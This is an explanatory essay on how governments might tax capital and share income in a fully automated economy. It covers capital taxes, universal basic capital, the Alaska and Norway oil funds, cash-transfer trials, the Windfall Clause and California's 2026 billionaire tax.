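In Korinek and Lockwood's most unusual case, AI systems own the capital and reinvest nearly everything, or a few owners do so because they already have all they want. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy, so the government has to tax the capital directly. It must decide how much to take each year, much like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%.

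Suppose this capital is worth 100 and grows by 20% a year before tax. A 10% tax brings in 12 in the first year, and a 4% tax brings in 4.8. After about 15 years the lower tax brings in more each year, because it has left more capital to grow, and after 50 years it brings in ten times as much. People who need the money now would reasonably choose the higher rate. With a different assumption about how people trade present against future consumption, the recommended rate in the same model is about 11%.

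### When capital can leave

A national tax on capital works only if the capital stays in the country. Suppose an investor has $100 million of equipment in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor can't easily move a factory, but can reinvest all future earnings in the other country. Trammell and Patel point out that the speed of this shift depends on the rate of return. At 5%, the first year's earnings are only $10 million, and the low-tax country takes around a decade to have twice as much of the investor's equipment as the high-tax one. At a 100% return, this happens within the first year.

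They expect full automation to make capital more mobile for other reasons too. Equipment that quickly becomes obsolete needs constant replacement, and the replacements can be installed in another country. Factories that need no workers might operate in international waters or in space. Each country would then have to keep its tax low to avoid losing its machines.

An agreement between countries would solve the problem, but it could become harder to reach. Tax havens today have small populations and therefore small economies, so larger countries can easily pressure them. A fully automated haven could keep attracting capital until its economy outgrew those of the countries that wanted to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will also make agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but they call this hope tenuous.

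Some taxes are harder to avoid by moving machines abroad. People care more about where they live than where their machines are, so a government can tax their consumption where they live. It can also charge a company according to its sales in the country, an idea Growiec and colleagues cite from a 2025 proposal for universal basic capital. A foreign owner then pays to sell to local customers, wherever the factory is. But if those customers have no incomes, there are few sales to tax.

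### What would work at each stage of automation

Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals across three stages of AI development. In the first, AI is only a tool. In the second, it does some essential tasks alone but still needs people for others. In the third, it can do everything essential. For each stage, they ask which input is scarce, because most of the income goes to the scarce input.

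In the first two stages, people are still scarce in the long run. The owners of AI may take a growing share of income for a while, but that share falls again as AI becomes abundant, and wages regain much of their importance. Ordinary income taxes still work, but they need frequent adjustment. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds that as AI becomes more productive, the tax on workers who gain from it has to change to compensate those it replaces.

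In the third stage, the scarce input is the hardware that AI runs on and controls, such as chips and robots. Software can be copied onto any suitable machine, so Growiec and colleagues expect its share of income to fall towards zero while the share of hardware and other physical capital approaches 100%. Only policies that spread ownership of this capital, or the income from it, would then have much effect on inequality.

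| Policy | Gap in ownership | Gap in income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Narrows | Narrows |
| Tax on capital or compute, paid out as a basic income | Unchanged | Narrows |
| Sale of permits to build compute and robots, paid out as a basic income | Unchanged | Narrows |
| Tax on land, energy or consumption, paid out as a basic income | Unchanged | Narrows, but less reliably |
| Token tax, paid out as a basic income | Unchanged | No lasting effect |

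In the 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments cap the production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them and pay everyone a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies must buy a permit before they build, so the charge is harder to evade than a tax on later profits.

The ranking depends on software becoming cheap. If Wossnig is right that the makers of the best models will keep charging well above cost, a token tax could raise money for a long time. Growiec and colleagues don't estimate how large any of these effects would be, so a government can't use their table to set a tax rate.

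### A payment or a share?

Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital to a basic income paid from capital taxes, although both can produce the same incomes at first. A share in the machines earns more as the machines multiply, but a basic income keeps up only if the law ties it to capital income. Owners would have good reason to lobby for a weaker link. If output grew by 15% a year, a fixed payment that began at 10% of output would fall to 0.6% of output after 20 years.

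People who own a share can sell it, and those with no other income may have to. Russia gave almost every citizen a privatisation voucher in the early 1990s. Many people sold theirs quickly and cheaply, and within a few years, helped by later insider deals, a small group controlled the most valuable companies. Under full automation, such a mistake would be permanent. Growiec and colleagues therefore insist that people should not be able to transfer their shares or accumulate other people's. Trammell and Patel suggest that the law may even have to limit how fast people can spend their capital.

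A 1971 settlement of Native land claims gave Alaska Natives shares in new corporations that own land and run businesses. The settlement barred them from selling the shares, and Congress later extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. Children born after the settlement did not receive shares automatically, so in many families some members owned shares and others had none until they inherited them. In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), the economist John Roemer proposed a scheme that would avoid this. Everyone would receive coupons on reaching adulthood and could invest them in competing funds but never exchange them for cash. When a person died, their coupons would return to the state.

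The United States now has a very small programme that gives people capital. Its 2025 tax law puts $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. After 18 years, that would be worth about $2,400 at a 5% annual return or about $27,000 at 20%. The child can withdraw the money as an adult, so the programme gives young people a start but not necessarily a lasting income.

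Any scheme that paid people enough to live on would need an enormous amount of capital. The richest 0.1% of Americans own about $28 trillion. If a public fund took all of it and paid out 4% a year, each American would get about $3,300 a year. If those holdings grew tenfold, each would get about $33,000. Universal basic capital could therefore replace wages in a much richer economy, but not in today's.

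### Alaska and Norway

In 1976, Alaska began putting part of its oil revenue into a fund, after legislators had quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million. The fund invests around the world and has paid a dividend to almost every resident, including children, since 1982. It was worth $91.9 billion in its latest annual report, or about $124,000 per resident, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

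The $3.8 billion that went to the state budget comes to about $5,100 per resident. El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026) reports that the 2026 dividend was $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs. Most of the remaining money helps pay for schools, roads and other services, which benefit residents, but they don't decide how to spend it.

The dividend also shows how easily a government can cut a payment. For decades, a formula based on the fund's earnings set the amount. In 2016, with oil revenue down, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depends on an annual decision by politicians. The amount has varied widely since then. Alaskans each received $3,284 in 2022, including an energy payment, and $1,312 in 2023.

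In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) tested whether the dividend made Alaskans stop working. Everyone in the state receives it, so they compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs. The share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points (17%) higher, though this could include people who would otherwise not have worked.

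Earlier research on lottery winners implies that the dividend should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think recipients' spending created enough jobs to offset this, because employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell outside the state. But the average family received only about $3,900 a year, which few people could live on.

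Norway's oil fund was worth about 21 trillion kroner at the end of 2025, roughly $2.1 trillion, or about $375,000 for each Norwegian. The fund pays no dividends to citizens. A budget guideline lets the government spend about 3% of it in an average year, around $11,000 per person, and the money goes into the same budget as tax revenue. Norwegians can't sell their share or lose it in a bad investment of their own, but they also can't take it with them if they move abroad.

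### What cash trials can show

The largest recent American trial gave people much more than Alaska does. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, most of them with low incomes. It chose 1,000 of them at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, which raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%. The other 2,000 received $50 a month.

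In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to have a job. Excluding the payments, their incomes were about $1,500 a year lower. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not find better jobs.

The money raised household spending by about $310 a month, especially on food, rent and transport. Recipients' savings and other assets grew, but so did their debts, so three years of payments left their net worth almost unchanged. On this evidence, a basic income can support people while it lasts but is unlikely to make them owners of capital.

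Stress and hunger fell sharply in the first year, but the improvement did not last. The researchers found no improvement in physical health, even in blood tests, although recipients used more hospital and dental care. Three years may be too short for some benefits to appear, but the results are disappointing for anyone who hoped cash alone would improve health.

A trial like this provides little evidence about an economy without wages. Most recipients had other income and knew the payments would end, so few could sensibly give up a career. With only 1,000 recipients, landlords had no reason to raise rents across a whole city. Outside money paid for the trial, so nobody had to pay higher taxes. The trial also couldn't test whether elected governments would cut the payments.

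The usual objection to a basic income, that people would work less, would be much weaker after full automation. Today, when a cashier works fewer hours, the shop has to find someone else or close earlier. If a machine could do the work just as well, the customers would lose nothing. But the question of who finances the basic income would matter more than it does now.

### Promises to share

Companies could also commit, before they become rich, to sharing their profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) sets out the best-known version, in which an AI developer signs a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they reach an extraordinary size, such as 1% of world output. The promise costs little when the company makes it, because such profits are unlikely, and it could win goodwill from staff and governments.

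Suppose a clause required companies to give away 20% of profits above 1% of world output. A company with profits equal to 5% of world output would have to give away about $900 billion a year at today's prices, or around $110 for each person in the world. That would change the lives of the poorest people but would not replace anyone's wages in a rich country. A company might also avoid the clause by moving profits to a subsidiary, and a company that powerful could be hard to take to court.

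OpenAI's history shows how such promises can change. It originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and anything above that was to go to its non-profit parent. In a 2025 restructuring, it dropped the cap and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company's shares. This may be a good exchange for the public, since the shares can pay off long before profits reach any cap, but the public had no vote on it. Axios reported that in May 2026 the OpenAI Foundation committed $250 million, or about 74 cents per American, to helping workers and communities through the disruption and testing ways to share the gains.

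Dario Amodei has written that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they keep their word, the sums could be very large. But the founders choose the causes, so people who depend on these gifts for a living don't have secure means.

### The proposals of 2026

In its April policy paper, OpenAI proposes a public wealth fund, taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labour, and a four-day working week. Elon Musk wants the federal government to send everyone a "universal high income", and argues that robots will produce enough to prevent inflation. Jeff Bezos would exempt the lower half of earners from federal income tax, which would not help people who no longer earn wages. Senator Warren has called for new taxes on wealth and data centres.

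Altman's "universal basic compute" could mean giving each person either ownership of part of the hardware or a fixed amount of AI use. Ownership would be a form of universal basic capital, invested in what Growiec and colleagues expect to be the scarcest input. The market value of a fixed amount of use would fall as fast as the price of AI.

Public wealth funds appeal to people who otherwise disagree. Korinek and Lockwood like them because they work as insurance, since they would pay most if AI took over the economy and wages collapsed. But the market price of AI shares already reflects the profits investors expect, so a government that buys at that price comes out ahead of other investors only if AI does better than they expect. To get the shares for less, the government would have to take them, as Senator Bernie Sanders proposes for half of AI companies' stock, and investors might then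 fear that it would take more later.

### California's billionaire tax

California provided the year's biggest test of taxing wealth directly. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, excluding real estate and some retirement savings. Health care would have received 90% of the money. In November, 52% of voters rejected it. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets unless voters reverse it, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*.

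Supporters expected the tax to raise $100 billion over five years. A Stanford study cited by CBS News estimated only about $30 billion, partly because billionaires who had already left California had taken about 30% of the state's billionaire wealth with them. Even the higher estimate amounts to a one-time sum of about $2,500 per Californian.

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, moved to Nevada late in 2025, just before the date that decided who would owe the tax. Ynet's *The ‘Avengers’ won* reports that he then gave $102 million to the campaign against it. The tax on his fortune of about $260 billion would have been around $13 billion. These departures are good evidence that very rich people will move to avoid a state tax, but moving to Nevada is much easier than leaving the United States, which taxes its citizens wherever they live.

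The measure tried to prevent such moves by taxing anyone who had lived in California at the start of 2026. The California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained* predicted a legal challenge to that rule and warned that the state could lose future income tax from people who left for good. Some owners would also have struggled to raise the cash. Much of Patrick Collison's fortune is in shares of Stripe, a private payments company, which he can't sell as easily as public stock. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* says nine European countries have repealed their wealth taxes, in part because the taxes cost so much to administer.

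Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu were among the economists who supported the tax. Their open letter pointed out that between 2019 and 2025 California's billionaires paid income tax equal to only 1.6% of the growth in their wealth. Income tax misses most of that growth because nobody owes tax on an asset's rise in value until they sell the asset.

Opponents outspent supporters by ten to one, which fits the worry that rich people can use their money to block taxes on themselves. But the governor, the state's main teachers' union and its medical association also opposed the measure, so money was probably not the only reason it lost. Voters were still willing to tax the rich in other ways. Californians extended a higher income tax on people earning over $371,000, and Washington and Colorado voted for higher taxes on incomes above $1 million.

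Those income taxes are easier to collect, but they would miss much of the wealth that full automation could create, since an owner can let shares grow for decades without selling them. Taxing that wealth would be left to the federal government, or to several governments together.

### Growth and dependence on the state

Capital taxes could reduce growth more after full automation than they do now, as their critics argue. At present, growth in rich countries comes mainly from better technology, so lower saving makes a country somewhat poorer without permanently slowing its growth. Trammell and Patel accept that in an economy of self-reproducing machines, lower saving would slow growth every year, and the loss would compound.

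How much slower growth matters to people depends on what they already have. If a tax cut annual growth from 16% to 12%, output after 20 years would be almost ten times its starting level instead of nearly twenty times. People with no wages or shares would gladly accept the smaller economy in return for a tenth of its output. The loss is also smaller if the state reinvests the revenue, for example through a wealth fund.

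Dependence on the state is a more difficult objection. If most people lived on a government payment, officials who controlled it could threaten to stop it, and rulers who no longer needed workers might have little reason to keep paying. A public fund that owned enough to support everyone would also hold a large share of the votes in most big companies, so whoever ran it could control much of the economy. Norway's fund has avoided this partly by spreading its money so widely that it owns only about 1.5% of the world's listed shares.

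Roemer's competing funds would divide this power, and individual shares would make it harder for an official to punish one person. Neither would protect people from a government that could change the law. Alaska's constitution forbids legislators to spend the fund's principal but doesn't protect the dividend, and they have left the principal alone while repeatedly cutting the dividend.
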